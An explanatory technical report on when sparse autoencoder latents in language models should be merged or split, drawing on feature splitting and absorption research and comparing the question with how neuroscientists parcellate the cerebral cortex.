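# Deciding when learned features in a neural network should be merged or split

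## Why the number of learned features is uncertain

A neural network processes its input as lists of numbers. A language model, for example, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer of the model computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A list of 512 activations is a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the activation space. Much research on how networks work internally assumes that certain directions in this space have meanings. For instance, the further a point lies along the direction for French text, the more strongly the network represents the text as French.

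Each number in the list is called a neuron, and most neurons have more than one meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), a summary of research at the AI company, describes a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as few of the properties are present at once. Because of superposition, the size of a layer does not reveal how many properties it represents, so researchers have to estimate both the properties and their number from the activations.

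### Sparse autoencoders, latents and features

A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is usually larger than the number of neurons:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Training sets the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the vector $b_{\text{enc}}$. The function $\sigma$ is often a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of $m$ learned directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$ plus a constant:

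$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the general form of the quantity that training tries to make small, leaving aside an extra term that some versions need:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, such as the sum of all the numbers in $f(x)$. A larger $\lambda$ generally gives a sparser code but more reconstruction error. The Top-K version instead gets sparsity by keeping the $k$ highest scores on each input and setting the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers both the ReLU and Top-K versions.

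Each activation $f_i$ and its direction $d_i$ together form a latent. The width of the dictionary is the number of latents, $m$. Its sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of latents active on an input (a lower L0 means a sparser code). Whoever trains the SAE chooses the width directly and controls the sparsity through $\lambda$ or $k$.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) reserves "latent" for the learned component and "feature" for a property of the model's representations or behavior that such components may capture. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents and has no term for matching features, so whether the latents match the network's own features one to one is an empirical question.

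The widths of published dictionaries are therefore weak evidence of how many features a network has, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. One dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which about 12 million are ever active. According to the release notes for Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, having 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

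### One base64 latent becomes three

The standard example of the problem comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early study that, like many later papers, calls its latents "features". The team trained SAEs of many widths, from 512 to 131,072, on the same 512-neuron layer of a very small language model. One thing they looked for was base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as text that looks like a random string of letters and digits.

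At a dictionary width of 512, the only base64 latent seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. At width 4,096, three latents together covered roughly the same tokens. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third had no obvious rule at first, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. When the team decoded its top examples, they found ordinary ASCII text. At width 16,384 there were many more base64 latents. Researchers call this feature splitting, where several more specific latents in a wide dictionary replace one broad latent in a narrow one.

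The evidence is mixed on whether this small model has one base64 feature, three, or dozens. The letter and digit latents raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, and latents for similar contexts tend to have similar directions, which supports counting them as one feature. But after a single digit, the model correctly assigns a much lower probability to another digit, because the tokenizer would have joined two adjacent digits into one token. The model therefore uses the difference between letters and digits in its predictions.

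Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealized set of "true features" that a dictionary of unlimited size would return, and that narrower dictionaries summarize this set. If so, the exact width matters less. They also allowed that the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question. When they compared dictionaries of different widths, the latents did not form a simple tree, because latents at one width could both split and merge at the next.

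Later work has mostly strengthened this doubt. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller ones). They found that small dictionaries miss information and that latents in large ones often break down into parts. They concluded that the choice of dictionary width is subjective and should depend on the task. Features can also split when they have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two features, in which a dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two.

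### What one can decide, and what a mistake costs

Keeping the three base64 latents separate is the right choice if the network treats letters, digits and encoded text differently in ways that matter for the researcher's purpose. If the boundaries between the latents come from the dictionary and the network does not use them, it is better to replace all three latents with one that fires whenever any of them would have fired.

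A third option is to keep the latents but treat the space that their directions span as the unit. This suits properties that one number cannot express. Engels and colleagues, whose results Shi and colleagues review, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional plane of activation space. A latent for Monday would then mark one stretch of the circle, and if the circle represents a single feature, that feature would be the position on it. Researchers still disagree about whether it is one feature or a trace of several correlated ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes such cases as groups of features that vary together continuously and form one geometric object. Replacing several latents with one and treating them as a group are both kinds of merge.

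The last option is to keep two levels, a parent and its children. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a latent for punctuation marks may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. A flat list of latents has to lose either the general category or the specific ones, even though the network may use punctuation in general in one place and commas in another.

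The harm from a wrong choice depends on how the latents are used. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, which can produce too broad a label. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that anyone would label "Arabic script", but it did not activate on several occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", where a different latent did. A monitor built on the first latent alone would miss some of the most common tokens in Arabic. Other latents are too narrow to label at all. In GPT-2 small, an older language model from OpenAI, Makelov and colleagues found a single yes-or-no property of a prompt spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no recognizable theme.

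The number of learned features can depend on the dictionary's size and training objective as well as on the network. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each color and each shape, while a large one might have nine, one for each combination such as "blue square". The network is the same in both cases. In a more extreme, real example from the survey by Shi and colleagues, an SAE with the usual objective placed 593 latents around one direction, while an SAE with an objective based on the model's outputs placed two. Altering the activations along that direction barely changed the model's output, except at the first token, so the number of latents would have been a very misleading measure of importance.

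Ablating a latent means setting its activation to zero and running the rest of the network, which shows what the latent contributes. If someone ablates only the letter latent, the digit and encoded-text latents may still support base64 predictions, in which case the experimenter will underestimate how much the network relies on base64. If someone ablates too large a group, the output changes, but the experimenter cannot tell which latent in the group was responsible.

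Steering means holding a latent at a high value to change the network's output in a particular way, and a careless merge would make steering worse. A single averaged base64 direction would blur the rule about digits following digits. With the days of the week, pushing harder along the Monday direction would strengthen Monday but never produce Tuesday, because moving from one day to the next requires rotating within the plane.

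### The same question in brain mapping

Neuroscientists have argued for more than a century about how many regions make up the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. A brain scan divides the cortex and the other grey matter into small cubes called voxels. Eickhoff, Constable and Yeo (2018), in *Topographic organization of the cerebral cortex and brain cartography*, put the usual number of voxels at 200,000 to 400,000 and argue that the brain is almost certainly not organized at that level. Brain mappers therefore group locations that behave alike into regions called parcels, and the resulting map is called a parcellation. Some methods cluster similar locations, and others detect abrupt borders between neighbors.

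By the classical standard, a cortical area should differ from its neighbors in function, in the fine structure of its tissue and in its connections to other regions. In the sensory cortex, it should also contain a complete map of, for example, the visual field. These criteria do not always agree. Eickhoff and colleagues note that borders from different kinds of measurement usually fall in the same places when they appear, but that probably no border appears in every measurement. They concede that the size of difference needed to count as a border is ultimately arbitrary.

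They also say there is no single correct number of parcels, because the brain is organized in levels and the useful level depends on the data and the question. The cortex has several million columns, which are tiny vertical groups of cells, but it also has somewhere between 5 and 15 large networks. They expect no final map in the foreseeable future. Leask and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about dictionary width, though brain mappers have dealt with this problem for much longer.

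### How far the comparison goes

The comparison works as follows. A latent is like a location in the brain, and a group of latents is like a parcel. The number of groups corresponds to the number of parcels. Functional connectivity, which is the correlation between the signals at two brain locations over time, corresponds to co-activation, the tendency of two latents to fire on the same inputs. For two latents whose activations on an input are $a$ and $b$, Suvorikova and colleagues define co-activation as

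$$\text{co-activation} = \frac{\overline{ab}}{\sqrt{\overline{a^2}\;\overline{b^2}}}$$

where a bar marks an average over all inputs. The value is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) has already applied part of the brain parcellation approach to latents. It groups latents that often occur together into "lobes", one of which covers code and mathematics, and finds that latents in the same lobe also tend to have similar decoder directions. But lobes are very broad, and two latents in the same lobe are not necessarily the same feature. Nobody appears to have used the criteria of brain parcellation to decide whether particular latents should be merged or split, so the case for doing so rests on an analogy with several weak points.

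The most obvious difference from brain mapping is that latents are not laid out on a surface like the cortex. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the order of the columns in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 41 is not next to latent 42 in any meaningful sense. Brain mappers can check whether a parcel forms one connected patch and search the cortical surface for borders. The nearest substitute in a dictionary is the angle between decoder directions, but training produces those directions along with the rest of the dictionary.

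Latents also overlap. Many are active on the same token, and one latent can reasonably belong to several groups. A "blue square" latent, for example, belongs with the latents for blue things and with those for squares. Most brain parcellations, by contrast, put each location in exactly one parcel, although a few newer methods allow mixed membership.

Co-activation is less like functional connectivity than it looks, as a clean split shows. Suppose a parent latent in a narrow dictionary has three children in a wide one, each child takes over a separate third of the parent's inputs (weighted by squared activation), and the activations are otherwise unchanged. In the model that Suvorikova and colleagues use for splitting, each child's co-activation with the parent is then $\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 0.58. The children's co-activation with each other is exactly 0, since no input activates two of them.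 A brain mapper would hardly put three uncorrelated locations in one parcel, yet these latents are the most natural candidates for a merge. Counting co-activation over whole documents instead of single tokens would reduce the problem, because the digits and letters of a base64 string do appear in the same document.

The number of latents depends on the dictionary width chosen for training. A wider dictionary is a new solution to a new optimization problem, and some of its latents resemble the old ones while others have no counterpart. Voxel size in a brain scan is also a choice, but a finer scan samples the same tissue in more detail, and the cortical column limits how fine a useful map can be. Dictionary width has no obvious limit of this kind. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that widening an SAE keeps refining its categories until every separate direction in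 the data has its own concept.

Neural networks are easier to examine than living human brains. Brain imaging is indirect and noisy, and researchers cannot put a living person's brain tissue under a microscope to check a border between areas. In a network, as Anthropic notes, researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. Someone who doubts a merge can ablate the whole group and then each member separately on the same text, and compare the results.

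## How brain mappers divide the cortex into regions

Most parcellation methods start with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data from people lying in a scanner with no task to do. The scanner records a signal related to blood oxygen at tens of thousands of points on the surface of the cortex, called vertices. A vertex's connectivity profile is its functional connectivity with all the other vertices. The methods differ in their criteria for treating a set of vertices as one region.

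### Borders where connectivity changes abruptly

In boundary mapping, a region is a patch of cortex that ends where the connectivity profile changes suddenly. Gordon and colleagues published the standard version for adults in 2016. Myers, Labonte and colleagues (2023), in *Functional parcellation of the neonatal brain*, applied it to newborns and described each step:

1. Correlate the signals of about 60,000 vertices with one another, which gives every vertex a profile.
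2. Correlate the profiles with one another. Each vertex now has a map of how closely every other vertex's profile resembles its own.
3. Compute how steeply each of these maps changes from one point on the cortex to the next, and average the results across people.
4. Treat each of the averaged maps as a landscape and flood it from its low points. Where two pools meet, mark a border.
5. Average all the border maps into one boundary map, which shows how often each vertex was a border.
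6. Flood the boundary map in the same way to get parcels, and merge two neighbors if the border between them is weak.

The number of parcels depends on the thresholds and isn't chosen directly. Myers and colleagues tried merging thresholds from 0.25 to 0.4 and picked 0.38 by eye because it best preserved the visible borders. A second threshold leaves the vertices with the highest boundary values outside every parcel. The adult version left out 10% of vertices, while the newborn version left out about half because that gave the most homogeneous parcels in other datasets. The procedure produced 304 parcels, and 283 remained after the team dropped 22 unreliable ones and edited a few odd shapes by hand.

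Gordon's adult map has 333 parcels. *Long-term neural and physiological phenotyping of a single human* reports 616 for one person, using a different merging threshold. Because so many settings differ between studies, these counts are weak evidence of whether one brain has more regions than another.

To do the same with latents, one would step from each latent to those with similar decoder directions and look for sudden changes in co-activation with the rest of the dictionary. This makes sense only where latents lie densely along a continuous shape, as latents for the days of the week might along their circle. Elsewhere, a latent may have no close neighbors to step to. In a 512-dimensional space, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.04, so unrelated latents would all be about equally far apart.

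### Clusters of similar connectivity

Clustering groups locations with similar connectivity into units, without looking for borders between them. The best-known example is *The organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity* by Yeo, Krienen and colleagues (2011), which used resting scans of 1,000 people. The locations in a unit can be any distance apart, so one network can include regions at the front and back of the brain.

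Schaefer, Kong and colleagues (2017) describe a similar procedure in *Local-Global Parcellation of the Human Cerebral Cortex from Intrinsic Functional Connectivity MRI*. For each person, they set the strongest 10% of correlations to one and the rest to zero, then average the results across people. They then fit a mixture model, which represents the data as a set of typical profiles and matches each location to one of them. The user must choose the number of profiles, and Yeo and colleagues published maps with 7 and 17 networks.

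The number of regions can vary even when the number of networks is fixed. Arslan, Ktena and colleagues (2017), in *Human Brain Mapping*, needed each region to be in one piece for a large comparison of methods, so they counted each separate patch of the 17 networks as its own region. This gave them 96 regions.

Craddock and colleagues' method keeps neighbors together from the start. In the version that Arslan and colleagues used, the cortex becomes a graph in which each vertex connects only to adjacent vertices, with the correlation of their signals as the strength of the link. The algorithm then cuts the graph into the requested number of pieces. For two pieces $A$ and $B$, it looks for a low value of

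$$\text{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)} + \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)}$$

where $\text{cut}(A,B)$ is the total strength of the severed links and $\text{vol}$ is the total strength of all links that touch a piece. A tiny piece has a small volume, so cutting it off is expensive. As a result, the regions tend to come out at similar sizes whether or not the brain's own regions do.

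Clustering latents by their profiles could avoid one problem with co-activation. The letter and digit latents for base64 do not fire together, but both might often fire alongside a latent for source code, which would give them matching profiles. However, latents for male and female first names might also have matching profiles, and distinguishing those is useful to a network. Profile clustering would therefore work only if features that the network distinguishes fire alongside different latents, which is doubtful. Normalized cuts also favors groups of equal size, but groups may differ greatly in size. One SAE had 593 latents around a single direction.

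### Combining borders with similarity

Schaefer and colleagues combined the two approaches because their strengths differ. Clustering should in theory produce more uniform parcels, because it optimizes for uniformity. Boundary mapping appears more sensitive to certain biological borders, such as the border between area 3, which processes touch, and area 4, which controls movement. The team compared the results of both approaches with borders that anatomists had found in stained tissue. For area 3, the borders from boundary mapping were on average 4.7 mm from the tissue border, and those from clustering were 5.1 mm away. For area 44, a probable language area, the distances were 5.8 and 6.6 mm. The combined model reduced the distance to 3.9 mm for area 3 and 4.2 mm for area 44.

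The model gives each vertex $v$ a parcel label $\ell_v$ and searches for the labels with the lowest total cost. In outline, the cost is

$$E(\ell) = \sum_v D(v,\ell_v) + \sum_{u \sim v} w_{uv}\,[\ell_u \neq \ell_v] + \sum_v R(v,\ell_v)$$

The first term is large if a vertex's signal differs from the signals in the rest of its parcel. The second adds a penalty $w_{uv}$ whenever two adjacent vertices have different labels. This penalty shrinks exponentially as the local change in connectivity grows, which favors borders where connectivity changes abruptly. The third term grows with distance from the parcel's center and keeps the parcel in one piece. If it stayed strong, every parcel would be round, so the algorithm gradually weakens it, in practice to zero for almost all parcels.

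The user again sets the number of parcels. Schaefer and colleagues released maps with 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 parcels, based on 1,489 people, because they do not believe that one resolution suits every application. When the maps compared had the same number of parcels, activity during tasks was more uniform within their parcels than within those of four earlier maps. The improvement was 4.7% over Gordon's map but only 0.8% over a map by Glasser and colleagues that draws on several kinds of measurement. Glasser's map followed the known borders in tissue and in the visual system more closely than Schaefer's did.

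A version for SAE latents could use decoder angles to define neighbors and co-activation profiles to measure similarity. It would penalize separating two latents with close directions unless their profiles differed sharply. Combining the two measures would help only if the angles carried information that the profiles lack. This would need checking, because both come from training the SAE on the same reconstruction task.

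### Overlapping components and sparse dictionaries

The methods described so far give each location a single label. Independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse dictionary learning instead model the signal at each location as a weighted sum of several components. Each component has a time course (its signal over the scan) and a map of its weights across the cortex, and the maps of different components may overlap.

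ICA usually begins by compressing the data to a number of dimensions that the user chooses. It then looks for the same number of components whose maps are as statistically independent as possible. Arslan and colleagues explain that the method assumes the scan is a mixture of independent sources, including brain networks and artifacts such as head movement. The Human Connectome Project, which supplied the scans for their comparison, offers ICA results with 25, 50, 100, 200 and 300 components.

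Applying ICA to latent activations would make sense for features that activate independently, but the split latents that people most want to merge are often alternatives to one another. If the letter latent is active on a token, for example, the digit latent is off, so knowing whether one is active helps predict whether the other is.

Sparse dictionary learning replaces independence with sparsity. Let $x_v$ be the list of signal values at location $v$, one for each time point. In its basic form, the method chooses $k$ time courses $d_1, \dots, d_k$, each of limited length, and weights $a_{vi}$ to minimize

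$$\sum_v \left( \Big\lVert x_v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_{vi}\, d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} |a_{vi}| \right)$$

A typical algorithm alternates between two steps. It holds the time courses fixed and finds the best sparse weights for every location, then holds the weights fixed and improves the time courses. Apart from the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, this is the SAE objective with a penalty on the sum of the activations. The parts correspond as follows:

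| Brain scan | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Location | Token |
| Time point | Neuron |
| Time course of a component | Decoder direction of a latent |
| Weight of a component at a location | Activation of a latent on a token |
| Map of a component | The tokens on which a latent fires, and how strongly |
| Number of components | Width |

In dictionary learning, tokens correspond to brain locations and each latent is already a region, though it can overlap with others, whereas in clustering and boundary mapping the latents correspond to locations. Under the dictionary-learning analogy, training an SAE parcellates the tokens, and the SAE's width sets the number of regions. Merging latents would then be like rejoining two parts of a brain network that a dictionary with too many components had separated.

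If each location may use only one component, with a weight of exactly one, the formula reduces to k-means, a standard clustering method that assigns each location to the nearest time course. Dictionary learning allows several components per location, so components can overlap, and a location can belong both to a broad network and to a specialized part of it.

The sparsity penalty can nevertheless remove the broad network. Suppose all locations in the visual cortex share a signal $p$. Those for the center of the visual field also carry a signal $c$, and those for its edge carry $e$ instead. Let the three signals have length one and be uncorrelated. A dictionary with the components $p$, $c$ and $e$ rebuilds a central location as $p + c$, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A second dictionary has only two components:

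$$\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{p+e}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The second dictionary rebuilds the same signal exactly with a single weight of $\sqrt{2}$, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. It has a lower penalty and fewer components, but none of them represents the visual cortex as a whole. The shared signal appears only as a correlation of 0.5 between the two components. The same arithmetic applies to an SAE, which helps explain how a dictionary can have latents for commas and periods but none for punctuation in general.

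Dictionary learning and SAEs don't match exactly. Dictionary learning solves a separate optimization problem to find each location's weights, whereas an SAE computes all its activations in one pass through the encoder and may miss the best sparse code. Brain weights can also be negative, unlike the activations of an SAE that uses a ReLU.

The more serious difference is that a brain dictionary usually has fewer components than there are time points. Once the components are fixed, there is normally only one best-fitting set of weights, even with no penalty. An SAE with 4,096 latents on 512 neurons can reconstruct the same activations in many ways, and which one it uses depends on the penalty and the encoder. SAE width therefore can't be chosen from a component count that works for brain scans.

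Brain-scan research also offers little evidence on the questions this report addresses. Arslan and colleagues list a 2011 dictionary-learning method by Varoquaux and colleagues among existing approaches, but they did not include any dictionary-learning methods in their comparison.

One can also apply dictionary learning to the latents themselves, by training a small second dictionary on the decoder directions of the first. Leask and colleagues did this and found that many latents break down into parts. These parts count as features only if the network uses them separately. The second dictionary cannot show that on its own, because it has a sparsity penalty too.

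### Agreement between several kinds of measurement

All these methods can draw a border from connectivity alone. Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016) used more kinds of evidence in *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*. They averaged data from 210 people into maps of cortical thickness, myelin (the fatty insulation of nerve fibers), activity during seven tasks, and resting connectivity. An algorithm marked the places where each map changed steeply. Two neuroanatomists then discarded artifacts, compared the candidate borders with earlier research, and drew the borders. A second algorithm adjusted their exact paths.

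In nearly all cases, a border had to meet four criteria:

- Steep changes in the same place in at least two independent maps.
- Similar changes at roughly the same place in both hemispheres.
- No correlation with known artifacts.
- Robust and statistically significant differences between the two sides.

Area 55b, a small area near the front of the brain, has less myelin than the areas on three sides of it. It responds strongly when people listen to stories, and this response drops off on every side. Its connections also differ from those of the two eye-movement areas above and below it. Any one of these measurements could mislead, but it is hard to explain why all three would change in the same place if there were no border.

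Glasser and colleagues divided each hemisphere into 180 areas, 97 of them new. They set no target beforehand, so the number depended on their criteria and the quality of the data. They think it is probably a lower bound. For example, other researchers had described areas 29 and 30 as separate, but the border between them was not visible in these scans, so the map combines them.

They also kept some areas whole despite variation within them. For example, the strip of cortex that handles touch and movement contains an orderly map of the body with five clear sections, which they call subareas rather than separate areas. Schaefer and colleagues lean toward splitting. They argue that distinguishing the hand region from the tongue region is probably useful when modeling a task in which people press a button. This resembles the choice between representing the days of the week with seven latents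 or with one circle.

In a second group of 210 people, the areas on either side of a border differed by more than one standard deviation in at least two of the four categories of measurement in 96% of cases. The categories were not fully independent, though. A program trained to find the areas in new individuals detected 96.6% of them with all the data and 96.4% without the task data. Glasser and colleagues suggest that the task data mostly duplicated information in the resting data. Even a well-supported area can look different in some people. In about 6% of the first group, area 55b was in two pieces in the left hemisphere.

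For latents, the rule would be to keep a split only if two kinds of evidence support it, such as the inputs that activate the latents and the effects of ablating them. The inputs clearly support splitting the base64 letter and digit latents, but the evidence on their effects is mixed. The rule works only if the two measurements could have disagreed, so decoder angles and co-activation may be too closely linked to count as separate evidence.

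### How 34 methods compared

Each team tends to test its own method in its own way. Arslan and colleagues ran the same tests on 10 methods for individual brains and 24 for groups, using scans from the Human Connectome Project. They built their own group maps from 100 people and tested all the group maps on another 100. Where they could set the number of regions, they tried every multiple of 50 from 50 to 500. They also included random parcels and "geometric" ones, made by clustering vertex coordinates without any brain signal.

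There were four kinds of criteria. The first was reproducibility, the overlap between maps from two scans of one person or from two groups. One measure of it is the Dice coefficient, which for two regions $X$ and $Y$ is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

The second criterion was fit to the connectivity data, assessed with measures including homogeneity and the silhouette coefficient. If a vertex's average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own parcel and $b$ to the neighboring parcels, its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. This approaches 1 when the vertex fits its own parcel much better than the neighboring ones, and is negative when it fits the neighboring ones better. The third was agreement with task activity, myelin and the classical tissue areas. The fourth was usefulness for network analysis, including how well a classifier could tell men's scans from women's.

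| Criterion | Did well | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Normalized cuts; geometric parcels in individuals | K-means in individuals |
| Fit to connectivity | K-means | Anatomical atlases |
| Agreement with task activity | K-means | Anatomical atlases in individuals |
| Agreement with tissue areas | Anatomical atlases; Glasser's map | K-means in groups |
| Network analysis | Little difference between most methods | Geometric parcels |

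No method did best on all four, and some of the top results should count for less. Glasser's map drew on myelin and earlier anatomical work, which gave it an advantage in agreement with tissue. Arslan and colleagues also warn that the ICA map may have been derived partly from the same people it was tested on.

Reproducibility alone doesn't show that a grouping of latents is meaningful. Geometric parcels were among the most repeatable maps of individual brains because they ignored the signal. Grouping latents by the first letter of their most common token would also give repeatable groups that show nothing about the network.

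Overlap scores penalize a map for splitting a region that another map leaves whole. If one map has a region of 100 vertices and another divides it into two halves of 50, each half has a Dice coefficient of only 0.67 with the whole, even though the outer borders match. Arslan and colleagues therefore also computed a score after joining such pieces. This raised reproducibility by up to 15% for methods that build regions by repeated merging, so part of the apparent disagreement came from how finely the maps were divided. A comparison of two SAEs could also report both scores, provided that the joined latents cover the same inputs as the broad latent.

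Homogeneity has more than one definition. Arslan and colleagues average the correlations between the profiles in a parcel. Myers and colleagues and *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth* use the share of variance explained by the first principal component, the direction along which the profiles vary most. For latents, the second definition tests whether one number is enough to describe a group. If the days of the week are seven directions spaced evenly around a circle, the first component explains only half the variance, so they would score badly even if they form a single feature.

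### How often the number is a choice

Researchers can adjust the number of regions in 22 of the 34 methods that Arslan and colleagues compared (8 of the 10 for individuals and 14 of the 24 for groups). The true share is higher, because the comparison lists Yeo's map as fixed even though its number of networks, 17, was also adjustable. *Temporal transitions of spontaneous brain activity*, for example, divides the rat brain into 40 parcels and says that this number was "arbitrarily selected".

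These scores don't show how many parcels are best. Homogeneity tends to rise as parcels shrink, and it would be perfect if every vertex were its own parcel, so mappers also compare a map with randomly moved copies of itself. Arslan and colleagues measured agreement with task activity using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra parcel, but they note that finer maps still always scored better. Homogeneity within groups of latents has the same flaw, since a group of one latent is always perfectly homogeneous.

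Some mappers start from outside evidence instead. Schaefer and colleagues cited an estimate that the whole human cortex has 300 to 400 areas, and used it to decide which versions of two earlier maps to compare with their own. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the number of features in a language model.

The remaining option is to choose the number of regions according to how they will be used. In the test with men's and women's scans, most methods were right more than 60% of the time with fewer than 150 regions and more than 70% of the time with more. The best result was 86%, at around 350 regions, and using more than that did not necessarily help. Arslan and colleagues conclude that a relatively large number of regions is needed to draw the borders of cortical areas, but does not seem necessary for effective network analysis.

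## Finding out why latents overlap or multiply

The training objective may itself have produced the overlapping or extra latents, whereas brain mappers can take the tissue as given and ask where to draw borders. It therefore helps to find the cause before merging or splitting any latents. Depending on the cause, they may belong together or apart. In some cases the dictionary is faulty, and regrouping its latents won't repair it.

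### Hierarchies and clean splits

Two features form a hierarchy if one, the child, is present only when the other, the parent, is also present. The word "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" is a parent of "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied hierarchies through spelling, where it is clear which tokens have the parent feature.

They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word with the answer missing. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word. A linear probe is a simple classifier based on one direction in activation space. They then compared each probe with the most similar latent in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

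No dictionary's latents matched the probes, partly because of ordinary feature splitting. In one dictionary, the letter L had two latents, one for tokens starting with "L" and one for tokens starting with "l". To detect such cases, the team trained probes that could use only the best $k$ latents and raised $k$ one at a time. They scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the right tokens and flags few wrong ones, and counted a split whenever one more latent raised F1 by at least 0.03. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, every extra latent added less than 0.01.

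Such a split does little harm, because both children are easy to find and together they cover the parent. Someone studying first letters can merge them into a unit that fires when either does, and someone studying capitalization can keep them apart. The probe result does not show whether the network treats "L" and "l" differently, because the probe predicts a label that a person chose.

A concept can also need several latents because of where its examples lie. A latent with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single latent can pick out a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates all its examples from everything else. If other examples surround the concept, several latents may isolate it jointly, each excluding the examples on one side. These latents should be merged into a unit that fires only when all of them do.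 If some of the parent concept's other examples lie among the child's, no number of latents can isolate the child this way.

### Absorption

The other, less obvious reason for the poor match was that a more specific latent sometimes fired in place of the general one. One dictionary had a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most S words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction.

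To see whether the network relied on this, Chanin and colleagues ablated latents one at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, and no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When they first removed the S direction from the "short" latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. So on this word, the information about the first letter came from a latent that people would label "short", an effect called feature absorption.

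Sparsity rewards absorption, as a two-feature example from the same study shows. Let $v_1$ ("starts with S") and $v_2$ ("short") be perpendicular directions of length one. An input is $v_1$ with probability $p_{10}$, $v_1 + v_2$ with probability $p_{11}$, and zero otherwise. Now consider dictionaries with two latents, no constants, and a number $\delta$ from 0 to 1 that sets the degree of absorption:

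| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| S latent | $v_1 - \delta v_2$ | $v_1$ |
| "short" latent | $v_2$ | $v_2 + \delta v_1$ |

On an S word other than "short", the S latent has activation 1 and the "short" latent 0, which rebuilds $v_1$ exactly. On "short", the S latent has activation $1-\delta$ and the "short" latent has 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,v_1 + (v_2 + \delta v_1) = v_1 + v_2,$$

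which is exact for every $\delta$. The average sum of the activations, however, is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

The penalty falls as $\delta$ rises, provided that "short" ever occurs. It is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the S latent does not activate on "short".

The example slightly overstates how much absorption lowers the penalty, because the second decoder direction can grow longer than one, and a longer direction needs less activation. If that direction is rescaled to length one, the penalty on "short" is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Shi and colleagues also point out that the argument compares dictionaries within one family and doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

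Experiments on artificial data fill some of this gap. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on data with four independent features, and it recovered every feature. When they let one feature occur only alongside another, the trained SAE showed absorption. A version of the Top-K SAE also showed absorption, even though it has no sparsity penalty, because absorption frees an active latent for use elsewhere.

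Absorption can also be partial. When the parent feature's strength varied, its latent still fired alongside the child, but at 0.22 instead of 1. When the child feature appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. An unusually weak latent on certain inputs is therefore also a warning sign of absorption, which can happen even when the child sometimes appears without the parent.

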